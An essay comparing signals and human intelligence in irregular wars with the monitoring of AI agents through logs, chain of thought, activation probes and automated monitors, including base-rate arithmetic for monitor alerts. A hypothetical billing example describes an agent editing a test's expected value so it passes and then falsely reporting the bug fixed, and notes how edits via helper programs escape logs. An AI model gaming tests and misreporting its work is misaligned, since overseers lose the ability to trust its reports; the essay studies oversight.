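# Can technical monitoring of AI systems replace human inspection? The lesson of signals intelligence in low-intensity conflict

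## The military claim and its counterpart in AI oversight

Low-intensity conflict is fighting below the level of conventional war, such as an insurgency or terrorist campaign and a government's efforts to defeat it. Armies in these conflicts gather intelligence by intercepting electronic signals and by getting information from people. A widely read online encyclopedia entry states that electronic and signals intelligence prove "largely ineffective" against low-intensity opponents, and that armies therefore need "more hands-on" human methods. The entry gives no citation for this. Soldiers and officials have written similar things, sometimes with reasons, but the entry's claim is a hypothesis to test.

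People who oversee AI systems face a related choice. Companies that run AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks step by step with little supervision, automatically collect large quantities of logs and scan them with software. People could instead read the logs, question the models and the staff, and visit the premises. If an army learns little about guerrillas by intercepting their communications, a company may learn little by scanning the logs of an AI system whose misconduct looks like ordinary work.

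### The terms

The usual American definition of low-intensity conflict comes from a 1990 field manual, the U.S. Army and Air Force's *Military Operations in Low Intensity Conflict*, which places such conflict "below conventional war and above the routine, peaceful competition among states". The category includes peacekeeping, disaster relief and single air strikes as well as insurgency and terrorism. The claim about signals fits some of these badly, since an air strike on another state may well encounter radars and a regular army's radio traffic. The claim makes most sense when the opponent is an armed group that is dispersed, lightly equipped and mixed with civilians.

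Signals intelligence, or SIGINT, is what an army or agency learns from intercepted emissions. *What is Intelligence?*, from the U.S. Office of the Director of National Intelligence, divides it into communications intelligence (COMINT), electronic intelligence (ELINT) and a specialised branch for signals from foreign instruments, such as those on a missile under test. COMINT comes from messages people send each other, for example by radio or telephone. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 2-0, Intelligence* defines ELINT as intelligence from emitters that do not carry communications, such as radars. An ELINT analyst can learn what type of radar is running and where, but has no messages to read.

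Human intelligence, or HUMINT, comes from people such as informants, agents, prisoners, patrols and residents. According to ODNI, most of it comes from people who collect openly, such as military attachés and officers who debrief travellers, although the public associates it with spying.

ELINT is part of SIGINT, although the encyclopedia sentence lists them side by side. The difference matters for the claim because guerrillas own few radars, which leaves ELINT with almost nothing to collect. They do talk to each other, though, and other kinds of SIGINT can try to intercept those communications.

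### Three claims in one

"Largely ineffective" could be true for at least three reasons, and they don't stand or fall together.

The simplest is that a low-intensity opponent emits little. The U.S. Army and Air Force described an insurgent enemy who may not yet mount "continuous or even frequent operations" and may have no easily observed formations. The U.S. Army's scouting manual, *TTPs For Reconnaissance And Surveillance And Intelligence Support To Counterreconnaissance*, gives more detail in a chapter on these conflicts. Its guerrillas command their units by walkie-talkie, citizens' band radio and portable military sets, use ham radio over long distances, and keep their messages brief. Such a force emits far less than an armoured division, but it still uses radio. Guerrilla radio operators also look for high ground because their sets need a clear line of sight, and a hilltop transmitter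 is easier for the other side to pick up. The Army listed radio interception and direction finding among the typical means of a brigade or battalion in such a conflict, which suggests it expected to find signals there.

The signals an opponent does emit may also be hard to tell from civilian ones. A voice on citizens' band may belong to a guerrilla or to a lorry driver. Physical traces are ambiguous too. Insurgents draw their supplies from the population, so their lines of communication "are not supply routes in the literal sense", as the U.S. Army and Air Force put it. A truck of rice on its way to a guerrilla camp looks like any other truck of rice. This difficulty isn't peculiar to signals. A patrol that meets the truck on the road has the same problem, unless somebody tells the soldiers where it is going.

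The third reason is that intercepts do not reveal intent. *The Function of Human Intelligence for Low-Intensity Conflict* (Allenbaugh, 1991), a US Army War College study by a lieutenant colonel, says that HUMINT may be the only source of insight into an opponent's intentions. It also cites an earlier joint military project's conclusion that technical systems "cannot read minds" or judge the character of the people who matter. The U.S. Air Force makes the weaker claim that HUMINT may in many cases be the best source on intentions. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects SIGINT for the United States, disagrees with the stronger claim. Its *Signals Intelligence (SIGINT) Overview* presents SIGINT as a window into adversaries' "capabilities, actions, and intentions".

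Neither side is neutral, since Allenbaugh was arguing for better HUMINT and the NSA was describing its own product. But much of the disagreement disappears once COMINT is distinguished from ELINT. Unlike a radar pulse, an intercepted order to attack at dawn contains a plan. An analyst who understands the order learns about as much about the commander's intention as a prisoner could supply, but can't ask a follow-up question.

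Little of this literature supports the words "largely ineffective". Allenbaugh accepted that technical collection makes "meaningful contributions" in low-intensity conflict, and he cited a general who thought HUMINT was potentially the most important weapon available but admitted it was "sometimes unreliable and vulnerable". The US Army and Air Force wrote that the value of good human and police intelligence "cannot be overstated", but in the same pages they asked for a system that draws on every source. More recently the Irregular Warfare Center, a US Defense Department body, called HUMINT "indispensable" in such conflicts, with Vietnam in mind. All of this is compatible with signals intelligence being very useful, because HUMINT can be indispensable without being sufficient.

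The U.S. Army manual describes how technical collection and patrols can work together. It treats patrols as one of the primary ways to get information and calls remote ground sensors "a valuable asset". These sensors detect movement on the ground, not radio traffic, so they are technical collection but not SIGINT. A sensor beside a suspected trail indicates how much traffic passes. The commander then sends a patrol, or sets up an observation post, to find out who is walking there. This is called cueing, or using one source of information to decide where to use a second that takes more effort.

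Doctrine of this kind records only what armies taught their officers. A better test is how signals and human sources performed in actual wars.

### What an AI system leaves on record

Unlike a guerrilla, an AI agent runs on computers whose owner can record much of what it does. These records come in layers, each with its own gaps.

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a billing program that miscounts the days in leap years. The program comes with 42 automatic tests that compare its results with the correct ones. One test fails because the program returns 365 days for 2028 instead of 366. The agent tries two repairs, and neither works. It then changes the expected number in the test to 365, runs all the tests again, and reports that it has fixed the bug and that all 42 tests pass.

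The outermost layer is network and infrastructure telemetry. Telemetry is data that a system automatically records about its own operation, which at this level includes connections, data volumes, processor load and error counts. For the billing job, it would show a nine-minute session, a few dozen requests to the model, no contact with an unfamiliar address and a normal exit. Nothing would look wrong, because the job behaves normally at this level. The same records would be much more useful against an agent that sent files to an outside server. This layer is the most similar to ELINT because it leaves out the content of the work.

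Tool calls hold more information. A language model acts by writing a request in a fixed format, for instance to open a file or run a command. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result. In the billing case, the log of these calls records the decisive edit, which replaced 366 with 365 in a test file, and the test run without failures that followed. A rule that flags every edit to a test file would catch this one, but it would also flag the many edits that programmers make for good reasons. The log does not record the reason for the edit. It can also omit actions. If the agent starts a program that changes forty files, the log may hold only the command that started it.

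The final output is what the customer sees, in this case the supposedly repaired code and the agent's report. The agent correctly reports that all 42 tests pass but falsely claims that the bug is fixed, and nothing in the report indicates how it got the tests to pass. The delivered code does contain the altered test, which anyone can find by comparing the code with the old version.

Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before an answer or an action. In the billing case, the model might write that the calendar code is hard to repair and that changing the expected value is simpler, which would be strong evidence of intent. If it wrote instead that the expected value looks wrong, an overseer would have to decide whether this was an honest mistake or a pretext. The chain of thought omits any computation the model does not write down, and it may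 not accurately explain why the model acted. Some developers show their customers only a summary of it. Where a company keeps the chain of thought, it is part of the transcript, which is the full record of one run and also includes the instructions, outputs and tool calls.

The layer beneath all this consists of the internal activations, the numbers that the model's network computes as it processes each piece of text. This layer is in one sense complete, because everything the model computes passes through it, but a long run produces billions of numbers that nobody can read directly and that are expensive to store in full. Researchers instead train a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, on examples they have labelled as honest or deceptive. A probe might give a high score when the billing agent writes that it has fixed the bug. The score would not show what the deception was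 about, and its reliability depends on how closely the training examples resemble the case at hand. Computing it also requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually does not have.

An automated monitor is a rule, a classifier or a language model that scans any of these layers and raises an alert when it finds something suspicious.

### What people do by hand

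Hands-on inspection begins with reading transcripts. A reader of the billing transcript would see two failed repairs, then the edit to the test, then a report that omits the edit. The meaning of the edit depends on this order, which a rule applied to one tool call at a time misses. The reader would also know, or could check in a minute, that 2028 has 366 days and that the old test was right. But reading a transcript of 100,000 words at 250 words a minute takes almost seven hours.

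An inspector can also ask the model whether it changed any tests and why, or run the task again with the test file locked to check how it behaves. An interceptor cannot follow up with a guerrilla in this way. However, once the session is over, the model may have no memory of it and may have to rely on whatever transcript the inspector supplies. Its account of its own motives could also be wrong.

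Interviews with staff can reveal facts that the transcripts don't contain. An engineer at the billing company might mention that the team switched off the alert for test edits last month because it went off forty times a day. Inspectors who work on the premises can also check for themselves which sessions the company logs, how long it keeps the logs, and whether the alert that managers describe exists.

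The military terms fit AI oversight imperfectly. Intelligence agencies sort their disciplines by where the information comes from, while the argument about AI oversight distinguishes between software and people as examiners. SIGINT employs many people, and the NSA writes that success depends on the skills of linguists, mathematicians, analysts and engineers. A linguist who reads an intercepted message is doing SIGINT. By the same standard, a person who reads an agent's transcript is closer to SIGINT than to HUMINT, and only questioning and visiting resemble HUMINT. Evidence from wars therefore bears more directly on whether records are enough than on whether a machine or a person should read them.

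Language models make the distinction between technical monitoring and human inspection even less clear. A model that processes the billing transcript can detect the failed repairs, the edit and the omission, and generate a plain-English explanation of why they look bad together, which until recently only people could do. It is still an automated monitor, because software examines the transcript and no person needs to look at it unless there is an alert. The same is true of a language model used to interview another model.

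### Where oversight can fail

ODNI describes intelligence work as a cycle of direction, collection, processing, exploitation and dissemination, and any stage can fail. For AI oversight, it helps to distinguish three points of failure.

Sometimes the signal was never recorded. For example, the billing agent might change the test through a helper program when the log records only the command that started that program. Neither a monitor nor a human reader could then find the edit in the log.

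A signal may also be recorded but misread or overlooked. For example, a log may contain an edit that a monitor scores as routine maintenance or a tired reviewer skims past. Records that nobody opens also fall into this category, because the information was available.

People may also understand the signal and not act on it. For example, the monitor raises an alert, an engineer confirms that the agent altered the test, and the company ships the code anyway because the release is due that afternoon.

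The remedies for these three problems have little in common. Missing records require more logging or a source outside the logs. Misreading requires better monitors or better readers. Inaction requires someone with the authority and willingness to stop a release. The military claim covers only the first two problems. An opponent who emits few signals leaves little to record, and one who blends into civilian life or hides their intent is easy to misread. Neither more signals nor more informants would help with inaction.

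## Technical and human intelligence in irregular wars

### Sensors on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

Between 1967 and 1972 the United States tried to monitor the Ho Chi Minh Trail with sensors that the Air Force dropped from aircraft. The trail was a network of jungle roads through Laos that North Vietnam used to supply the war in the South. The Air Force used sensors because the supply trucks drove at night and under trees, and because American ground troops could not enter neutral Laos in large numbers to stop them, as the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White* explains.

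The Air & Space Forces Association's *Igloo White* (2004), a history of the programme, describes a network of some 20,000 sensors, most of which detected sound or ground vibration. Aircraft dropped them in strings of five or six so that at least three in each string would survive the fall. Other aircraft circled day and night and relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand, where two of the most powerful computers then available stored the position of every sensor. As a convoy set off one sensor after another, analysts could work out its direction and speed, predict where the trucks would be, and sometimes get bombers there within five minutes. The crews bombed an area because the sensors could not locate a single truck precisely.

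Ground sensors are not SIGINT, but they do test the broader idea that machines are bad at finding an opponent who hides.

The sensors detected tens of thousands of trucks. Wind, thunder, rain and animals (especially frogs) also set them off, and the analysts had more trouble weeding out these false alarms than detecting traffic. North Vietnamese troops destroyed some sensors and fooled others. They drove animals up the trail, and they hung buckets of urine in the trees because one type of sensor detected people by the chemicals in their sweat and urine. The worst gaps were on roads without sensors. The Americans did not know about some routes, and the North Vietnamese built another mile or two of road every day. In 1972 North Vietnamese tanks drove the whole length of the trail into South Vietnam undetected.

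When Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, proposed the project in 1966, he estimated its cost at about $1 billion, including a fortified line across Vietnam that the Pentagon later cancelled. *IGLOO WHITE (Initial Phase)*, a military report, calls the programme "exceedingly costly and complex".

US agencies and officials disagreed about how many trucks the air strikes destroyed. The Air Force command in Saigon reported 6,000 destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in 1970–71. Staff of a Senate subcommittee wrote in 1971 that the last total exceeded the number of trucks the US embassy believed to exist in all of North Vietnam, and that most US officials took about 30 percent off such figures. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency took 75 percent off the pilots' claims. Depending on the discount, the 20,000 could mean 14,000 trucks or 5,000.

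The CIA doubted the Air Force's count because of reports from its agents in the enemy's ranks, so human sources served as a check on that count. The agents may also have been wrong. Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian, later calculated that North Vietnam imported roughly as many trucks from its allies as the Air Force claimed to have destroyed. That makes the claims less absurd, but North Vietnam may also have imported trucks to replace worn-out ones or to enlarge its fleet. The published totals don't separate the trucks that sensors found from those that aircrews found on their own.

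The same technology did better at Khe Sanh, a Marine outpost that came under siege in January 1968. Commanders sent sensors there that were meant for the barrier in Vietnam, and even the Marines, who had opposed the barrier, called them very effective for tracking the enemy. Khe Sanh was a small area with a garrison in the middle, whereas on the trail the Americans had no such force on the ground to follow up an alarm or check whether the next valley had a road.

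### Finding radios from the air

The strongest evidence against the claim comes from the same war. The Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, had full-time regiments that used high-frequency radio, which the Americans could hardly hear at first. *The Electronic Battlefield* explains that the American equipment was meant for Europe, while in the tropics the insurgents' signals went up at a steep angle. Listeners on the ground could reliably receive only the part that travelled along the surface, which reached about five miles.

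Operators who wanted to locate a transmitter therefore had to get dangerously close. In December 1961 the Viet Cong ambushed and killed one of them, James Davis, outside Saigon. According to *Direction Finding Goes Airborne*, the Army tried to improve its ground sets and then experimented with a helicopter before engineers fitted the equipment to a small propeller aeroplane. The first of these aeroplanes was ready by March 1962. An aircraft can take bearings on a transmitter from several points along its route, and the lines cross at the transmitter's approximate position, called a fix.

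The Viet Cong were transmitting regularly in 1961, but the receivers were in the wrong place, so anyone who judged by the intercepts would have concluded that they transmitted very little.

In August 1965 airborne direction finding helped locate the 1st Viet Cong Regiment, and US Marines attacked it from the air, sea and land in Operation Starlight. The aircraft kept supplying position fixes during the battle, so the Marines could adjust as the enemy moved. The Marine commander, Lieutenant General Lewis Walt, called the intelligence "a clinching factor in the decision to launch this operation", according to the U.S. Army's *Operation STARLIGHT*. An NSA account, *Operation Starlight*, makes the stronger claim that the Marines destroyed the regiment.

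The Marine Corps's official history of 1965, published in the 1970s, instead credits a deserter who revealed where the regiment was, and mentions only that another source confirmed this. Both accounts can be true. But governments keep successful interceptions secret for decades, while they can disclose a deserter's role at once, so a reader of the older histories would underestimate SIGINT.

The method soon became routine. In early 1966 the 1st Infantry Division, north of Saigon, began working directly with the radio unit. The unit gave priority to the enemy formations that most threatened the division and passed their positions straight to its command post, according to *Unknown Warriors*. *Action in II Corps, January-June 1967* reports that troops received 778 fixes, or about five a day, during one series of coastal operations in 1966 and 1967. By the time of Khe Sanh, fixes from the air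 had a reputation as "the most important single source of tactical intelligence", according to *SIGINT and the Khe Sanh Campaign*.

Much of this evidence comes from people with a professional interest in SIGINT, who remember its successes. A radio fix also gives only the radio's location. *Combat Operations in Late 1966* describes an operation in which electronic reports placed parts of the Viet Cong's top headquarters near the Cambodian border. American and South Vietnamese battalions went in, and B-52 bombers flew 225 sorties with "little verifiable results". The troops on the ground found supply caches but couldn't tell what share of the enemy's stores these were.

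The targets were also mostly regiments and headquarters, which needed radios because they were spread over miles of jungle. A village guerrilla who walked to the next hamlet with a message sent no radio signal for an aircraft to locate.

The communists also intercepted American radio, and were good at it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *NSA Releases History of American SIGINT and the Vietnam War*, the NSA's declassified history of the war, *Spartans in Darkness*, records that the communists sometimes went on Allied radio networks and called in artillery or air strikes on American units. General Creighton Abrams, the American commander, learned the extent of the problem only in early 1970. "They are reading our mail," he said, according to HistoryNet. Simple equipment was enough because the Americans talked so much over the radio, but American commanders had thought their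 enemy too primitive to intercept them.

### Mobile phones in Iraq

Guerrillas today are more likely to carry phones than military radios. Phone intercepts played a key role in finding Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the head of al-Qaeda in Iraq, whom US forces killed in 2006, according to Good Authority's *Will cell phones help insurgents or the regimes they oppose*. But a few famous successes aren't enough to establish how phones affect a war as a whole, and in theory they could help either insurgents or the governments they fight.

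Insurgents can use phones to coordinate attacks and detonate bombs, but an army can use the same phones to listen to the insurgents and track them. Residents can also inform on insurgents by calling or texting from home, without meeting a soldier where the neighbours might notice.

Insurgent groups disagreed about whether phones helped them. Shapiro and Siegel note in *Coordination and security* that insurgents in Afghanistan and India attacked phone networks, while those in Iraq threatened companies that did too little to maintain them. The Taliban ordered phone towers shut off at night to stop villagers from calling in tips.

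To measure the effect, *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (Shapiro and Weidmann, 2015) compares the locations and start dates of 2,416 cell towers with 168,730 attacks that coalition forces recorded between 2004 and 2009. The tower data came from Zain, Iraq's largest phone company.

They first looked at 63 districts month by month to see whether attacks fell after a district gained towers. In their strictest model, 1.8 extra towers (one standard deviation) were followed by 1.1 fewer attacks the next month, a drop of about 10 percent. This estimate is only weakly significant, and the effect faded after about two months.

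They then looked at the areas around 1,859 individual towers, for 120 days before and after each one went on the air. Some towers brought coverage to new places, while others mainly added capacity where phones already worked. The comparison was:

*effect of new coverage = (change in attacks around new-coverage towers) − (change in attacks around capacity towers)*

The subtraction addresses the objection that companies may have built towers in places that were about to calm down. If they had, attacks should have fallen around both kinds of tower, and the difference should have been near zero. Instead, where at least half of a tower's area was new to the network, the difference was 0.67 fewer attacks per fifteen days.

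Shapiro and Weidmann put this effect at about 40 percent in one place and more than half in another. The 40 percent figure is the better estimate, because the larger one seems to include a fall of 0.22 that new coverage can't explain, since it also occurred around the capacity towers.

#### Informants or intercepts?

Data on tips and intercepts are mostly secret, so Shapiro and Weidmann had to infer which had reduced the violence. They reasoned that interception mainly helps an army find important insurgents who operate over a wide area. If interception were responsible, attacks should fall across the district but not particularly around the new tower. Residents, however, report what happens in their own neighbourhood, so if tips were responsible, attacks should also fall near the tower. Attacks did fall there, and they fell most in Sunni districts. The coalition had the most trouble running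 informants in those districts, and insurgents watched their neighbours most closely, so a safe way to inform should have mattered most. Shapiro and Weidmann concluded, with some uncertainty, that most of the effect came from informants.

That is plausible but far from proven. A phone intercept can also lead soldiers to a bomb team in the next street, and Sunni districts had more insurgents to intercept. The two kinds of intelligence are hard to separate even in principle. An informant might give the army a phone number to track, and the tracked phone might lead to someone willing to give information. Both kinds of intelligence depend on the same tower, so counting towers and attacks can't show how much each contributed.

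One should not expect the same result everywhere. In a 2013 study of Africa that Shapiro and Weidmann discuss, Pierskalla and Hollenbach found that new phone coverage raised the chance of a recorded conflict event the next year by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Part of this may be better reporting, since news of an attack spreads more easily from places with phones. But many African governments also lacked the means to use the information that phones gave them, whereas the coalition in Iraq could act on a tip quickly and with a lot of force.

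### The Basra hotline

Berman, Felter and colleagues (2018) draw on many studies of this kind in *Small Wars, Big Data*. Griffiths (2019), a US Army officer, reviews the book in *Lessons From the Long War* and sums up its advice as getting information from civilians instead of trying to win their hearts and minds. Griffiths also repeats the claim that in Basra in 2006, one extra tip cut mortar attacks by 50 percent and roadside bombings by 15 percent.

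Shaver's (2016) *Information and Communication Technologies, Wartime Informing, and Insurgent Violence* analyses records from the Basra hotline but gives neither percentage. Both are also hard to take literally. The hotline received about four tips on an average day, and if each had halved mortar attacks, the four together would have cut attacks by 94 percent. At most, the figure could describe the effect of one tip more than usual.

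Shaver obtained daily counts of calls to the British-run hotline for eight months of 2006–07 and two months of 2009. Iraqi police officers answered the phones and classified each call when it came in. This matters because if the British had relabelled calls after raids, counting only those that led to successful raids as "tips", tips would have predicted success by definition.

Insurgents tried hard to make the tip line useless. Only about 1 percent of the calls in 2006–07 were tips. On the worst day, 10 October 2006, operators took 2,122 false calls and nine tips.

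The tips still seem to have helped. Shaver compared daily changes in attacks with changes in tips over the previous two weeks. When tips went up, troops found more roadside bombs and weapons caches, and about a week later there were fewer roadside bombings and mortar and rocket attacks. Attacks with small arms rose at first, perhaps because troops who acted on the tips got into firefights. This increase weakened once Shaver accounted for the weather. The total number of attacks did not change, so the study supports the view that tips help an army find weapons, but not that they made Basra less violent overall.

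The national hotline in Baghdad received about 5,000 calls a day, according to American documents that Shaver obtained, and its operators could answer roughly a fifth of them. Three out of four calls were harassment or death threats. From the rest, the operators wrote about 120 reports a day that had some intelligence value, but most of those reports led to no response.

### Collecting without understanding

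In 2010 Michael Flynn, a US general in charge of intelligence in Afghanistan, complained that American intelligence officers were "ignorant of local economics and landowners" and "hazy about who the powerbrokers are". The Pentagon then asked the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers, how to improve intelligence for counterinsurgency. Its report, *Counterinsurgency (COIN) Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance (ISR) Operations* (2011), draws on interviews with more than 100 officials and experts. Senior defence officials who were asked about counterinsurgency intelligence kept returning to airborne sensors and left out human and open sources. Sensors were already producing more data than analysts could process. In 2009 the Defense Department generated 62 percent of the government's requirements for open-source intelligence, such as local news and published research,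 but provided 3 percent of the money for it.

People who favour HUMINT sometimes cite another number from this report. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the board quoted a senior intelligence officer who said that "80 percent of useful operational data" for counterinsurgency does not come from "legacy intelligence organizations". This is one unnamed officer's estimate, and it doesn't compare HUMINT with SIGINT, because established intelligence organisations run spies as well as satellites. The 80 percent could come from aid workers, Afghan soldiers or newspapers. The report is good evidence that the Pentagon bought the wrong mix of intelligence, but it is little help in judging whether the Pentagon's intercepts were useful.

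A more recent case is Mali, where the government relies on Russia's Africa Corps, a force under the Russian defence ministry, to fight the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM. Small Wars Journal's *The Eyes See, the Hands Do* (2026), by David Heiner and Max Blumenfeld, blames a reliance on technical intelligence for the failure to stop JNIM from cutting off fuel to the capital, Bamako. The blockade required long preparation and many movements of fighters and vehicles. People outside government documented some of this from satellite images and other public sources, so the signs were detectable. Heiner and Blumenfeld conclude that the Russians and Malians did not understand these signs because they had few trusted local sources to explain what JNIM was planning.

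This is a reasonable guess, but the article can't establish what the Russians collected or what their analysts made of it. It suggests that JNIM deceives technical sensors, but it found no examples. It also describes insurgent attacks as undiminished, although by its own figures attacks by Islamist groups fell from 326 in 2023 to 279 in 2024. Its best point concerns the Mopti region, where village leaders met insurgents to negotiate local truces. From the air, such a meeting might look like insurgents gathering, and an army that bombed it would kill the people best able to give it information.

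Israel's failure before 7 October 2023 was more complete and is better documented. Hamas fighters crossed from Gaza that morning and killed about 1,200 people. The Israeli army's inquiries, published in February 2025, found that the army had obtained a Hamas plan for a large cross-border attack long before and had judged it unrealistic. On the night before the attack, intelligence officers noticed that dozens of Israeli SIM cards had become active in Gaza. Senior officers discussed this and other signs, found harmless explanations, and did not put the border on full alert. They believed Hamas was deterred and did not want a large war.

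Some people in Israeli intelligence had read the evidence correctly. *The New York Times* reported in November 2023 that an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's SIGINT agency, had warned in July that a Hamas exercise closely matched Hamas's attack plan. A colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

Even with more spies, Israel might have misjudged the threat. The army already had the plan, which is more than most informants could have delivered, and it would have judged an informant's report by the same mistaken belief about Hamas. A good spy might still have helped, especially with the date.

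### How human sources fail

Human sources exaggerate. A contributor to Small Wars Journal recalls that in Iraq a partner officer or a frightened civilian would often report 100 armed men, and the Americans learned to "drop a zero" and assume ten. Reports could also be partisan, with Shia sources playing down Shia violence against Sunnis and exaggerating Sunni violence against Shia. People can tell many lies in an intercepted conversation too, but they usually aren't talking to the army.

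People also stop talking, and often the army is to blame. Griffiths reports that in Iraq in 2007 and 2008, each civilian casualty the coalition caused was associated with almost one fewer tip a week. *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing*, by Wright, Condra and colleagues, found a similar effect for insurgents in Afghanistan, where civilians gave security forces more intelligence after insurgents harmed them. In Mali, according to Small Wars Journal, the Russians and their partners used violence and intimidation to try to get information, and civilians who feared retaliation stopped cooperating. Air and drone strikes rose from 84 in the first ten months of 2023 to 129 in the same months of 2024. An army that people won't talk to relies more on its sensors, and a badly aimed strike then gives them another reason not to cooperate.

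Human intelligence fails worst when a source works for the other side. Jordanian intelligence had recruited Humam al-Balawi, a Jordanian doctor, and the CIA hoped he would lead it to al-Qaeda's deputy leader. On 30 December 2009 he came to a CIA base near Khost, in eastern Afghanistan, and detonated a suicide vest among the people who had gathered to meet him. The bomb killed seven Americans working for the CIA, a Jordanian intelligence officer and an Afghan. Nobody had searched al-Balawi at the gate. The CIA's internal review, announced by its director in October 2010, found that a Jordanian officer had raised doubts about al-Balawi weeks before the attack and that the CIA officer who heard them had not passed them on.

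Sensors can mislead an army too, as they did in Laos when buckets of urine set them off. But a false informant can also be invited onto a base and attack the people there.

### Where each case broke down

The table sorts the main failures by whether the information was missing, misread or ignored. Some cases belong in more than one column.

| Case | Missing | Misread | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
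| Ho Chi Minh Trail | Traffic on roads without sensors | False alarms; disputed truck counts | |
| Viet Cong radio | Most transmissions, until aircraft took over in 1962 | | |
| Baghdad hotline | Four calls in five, which nobody answered | | Most of the useful reports |
| Mali | Tips from frightened civilians | Preparations for the blockade (probably) | |
| Israel, 2023 | | The attack plan; the SIM cards | The analyst's warning |
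| Khost, 2009 | | Al-Balawi's loyalty | The Jordanian officer's doubts |

Missing signals explain only the first two rows well, so the quietness of low-intensity opponents does not account for most of the failures. In the second row, the Americans solved the problem by moving their receivers into the air. In Mali and at the Baghdad hotline, the missing information was human. The most damaging errors, in Israel and at Khost, happened when people already had good information and either misjudged it or didn't pass it on. The failure in Israel mainly involved technical sources, and the one at Khost mainly involved a human source.

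Six cases can't show how common each type of failure is, especially since failures become well known while successful interceptions stay secret. But they are enough to reject the claim as worded in the encyclopedia entry.

### The claim that survives

The part about ELINT is probably right, and nothing in these cases counts against it.

In general, SIGINT works against the parts of an armed group that have to communicate over a distance. In Vietnam these were regiments and headquarters, and in Iraq they included even a leader as careful as Zarqawi. Interception reveals little about fighters who carry messages by hand. The army also needs receivers in the right place and somebody who can act on the result.

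Human sources are most valuable for explaining what technical collectors have found. A resident may know whether a meeting in Mopti is a truce negotiation or a war council, which an aerial photograph can't show. Residents share such information only if they can do so safely, and an army has to check what they report. "More hands-on" methods therefore complement signals intelligence. The evidence from Iraq doesn't support using them to replace it, because nobody has separated the effect of informants from that of intercepts.

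Information from people can also show where to aim technical surveillance. The hunt for Zarqawi reversed the order in the Army's scouting manual, in which a sensor cues a patrol. According to Mark Bowden's 2007 account in *The Atlantic*, American interrogators persuaded a prisoner to identify Zarqawi's spiritual adviser and explain how the adviser travelled to their meetings. The Americans already had drones over Iraq, but until then they had no reason to follow the adviser's car. A drone followed it to the house where Zarqawi was staying, and an air strike killed both men.

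## The arithmetic of detection, and where the comparison with AI holds

Only about one in a hundred calls to the Basra hotline was a tip, but those tips helped troops find bombs. Whether such a source is worth running depends on how rare the useful reports are and how much work it takes to sort them from the rest. The same is true of a monitor that scans an AI company's transcripts.

### Rates and precision

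A monitor's *detection rate* is the share of bad cases that it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are bad. *Precision* is the share of alerts that are correct. Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence changes a probability, gives precision in terms of the other three:

*precision = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ [detection rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)]*

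Suppose a company has a million transcripts, and in ten of them an agent does something bad. A monitor catches 90 percent of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. That makes nine true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so precision is 9/1,009, or 0.9 percent. At ten minutes per alert, one person needs 168 hours to read them all, about a month of full-time work.

A monitor can be worth keeping even when 99 percent of its alerts are false. The 1,009 transcripts it flags include nine of the ten being sought, while someone who reads 1,009 transcripts picked at random has only about a 1 percent chance of finding even one. The ratio of precision to base rate is called *lift*, and here it is about 890.

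Lift can be low even when precision is higher. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well language models detect fabricated references in academic papers. If 2 percent of references are fabricated, GPT-5.1's alerts have a precision of 4 percent, over four times the precision in the example above. But the lift is two, so a person checking those alerts would find fakes only twice as fast as one checking references at random.

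When bad cases are rare, precision depends mostly on the false positive rate. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intruders. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 before two-thirds of its alarms are real. At that rate, a detector that catches only 70 percent of intrusions still has a precision of 58 percent. In the transcript example, raising the detection rate to 100 percent would catch one more bad transcript, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01 percent would save 150 hours of reading. The company could cut the false positive rate by raising the score at which the monitor sends an alert, but the monitor would then miss more of the bad transcripts.

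Axelsson also worried that a security officer would learn to ignore alarms that were usually false, even if the officer had time to check them all. US counterterrorism agents had a similar complaint about SIGINT. Vice recounts that in 2006 an FBI official joked that leads from the NSA's wiretaps mostly meant more "calls to Pizza Hut".

How many false alarms a monitor can tolerate depends on how much harm each one does. Bruce Schneier, in *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror*, points out that a credit card company which wrongly suspects fraud only has to phone the customer. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) considers a monitor that checks a model's draft replies to customers. It assumes that an error costs $50 if it reaches the customer and that reviewing a correct draft costs 42 cents. On those figures, reviews pay for themselves whenever precision, the share of flagged drafts that contain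 errors, is above about 0.8 percent. A false terrorism lead does far more harm, because investigators lose days and an innocent person comes under suspicion. Reading a harmless transcript takes ten minutes and perhaps intrudes on a customer's privacy, so AI monitoring can tolerate more false alarms than counterterrorism can, unless every alert halts the agent in the middle of a job.

Published test results can make a monitor look more precise than it will be in use. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) note in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that misuse is rare in the world but common in a benchmark built to study it. They therefore report detection rates at a false positive rate below 10 percent, which doesn't depend on the base rate. But at 10 percent, a monitor would wrongly flag 100,000 of the million transcripts, which would take eight people a year to read.

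The false positive rate can also change in the field. *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026) evaluates classifiers that detect bad practices in the scripts programmers use to automate their work. One classifier had a precision of 88 percent on a test set in which half the cases were bad. If only 10 percent were bad and the error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall to 46 percent. On older scripts its false positive rate rose from 9.5 to 14.9 percent, so its precision was lower than one would calculate from the test-set error rates, even using the right base rate.

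### When the monitor is blind

All of this assumes that the monitor can recognise the behaviour. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) give a small example of a monitor that couldn't in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*. They searched transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find cases where a model had refused to do its task. The search found a few refusals but missed others that were just as clear, because the models had used different words.

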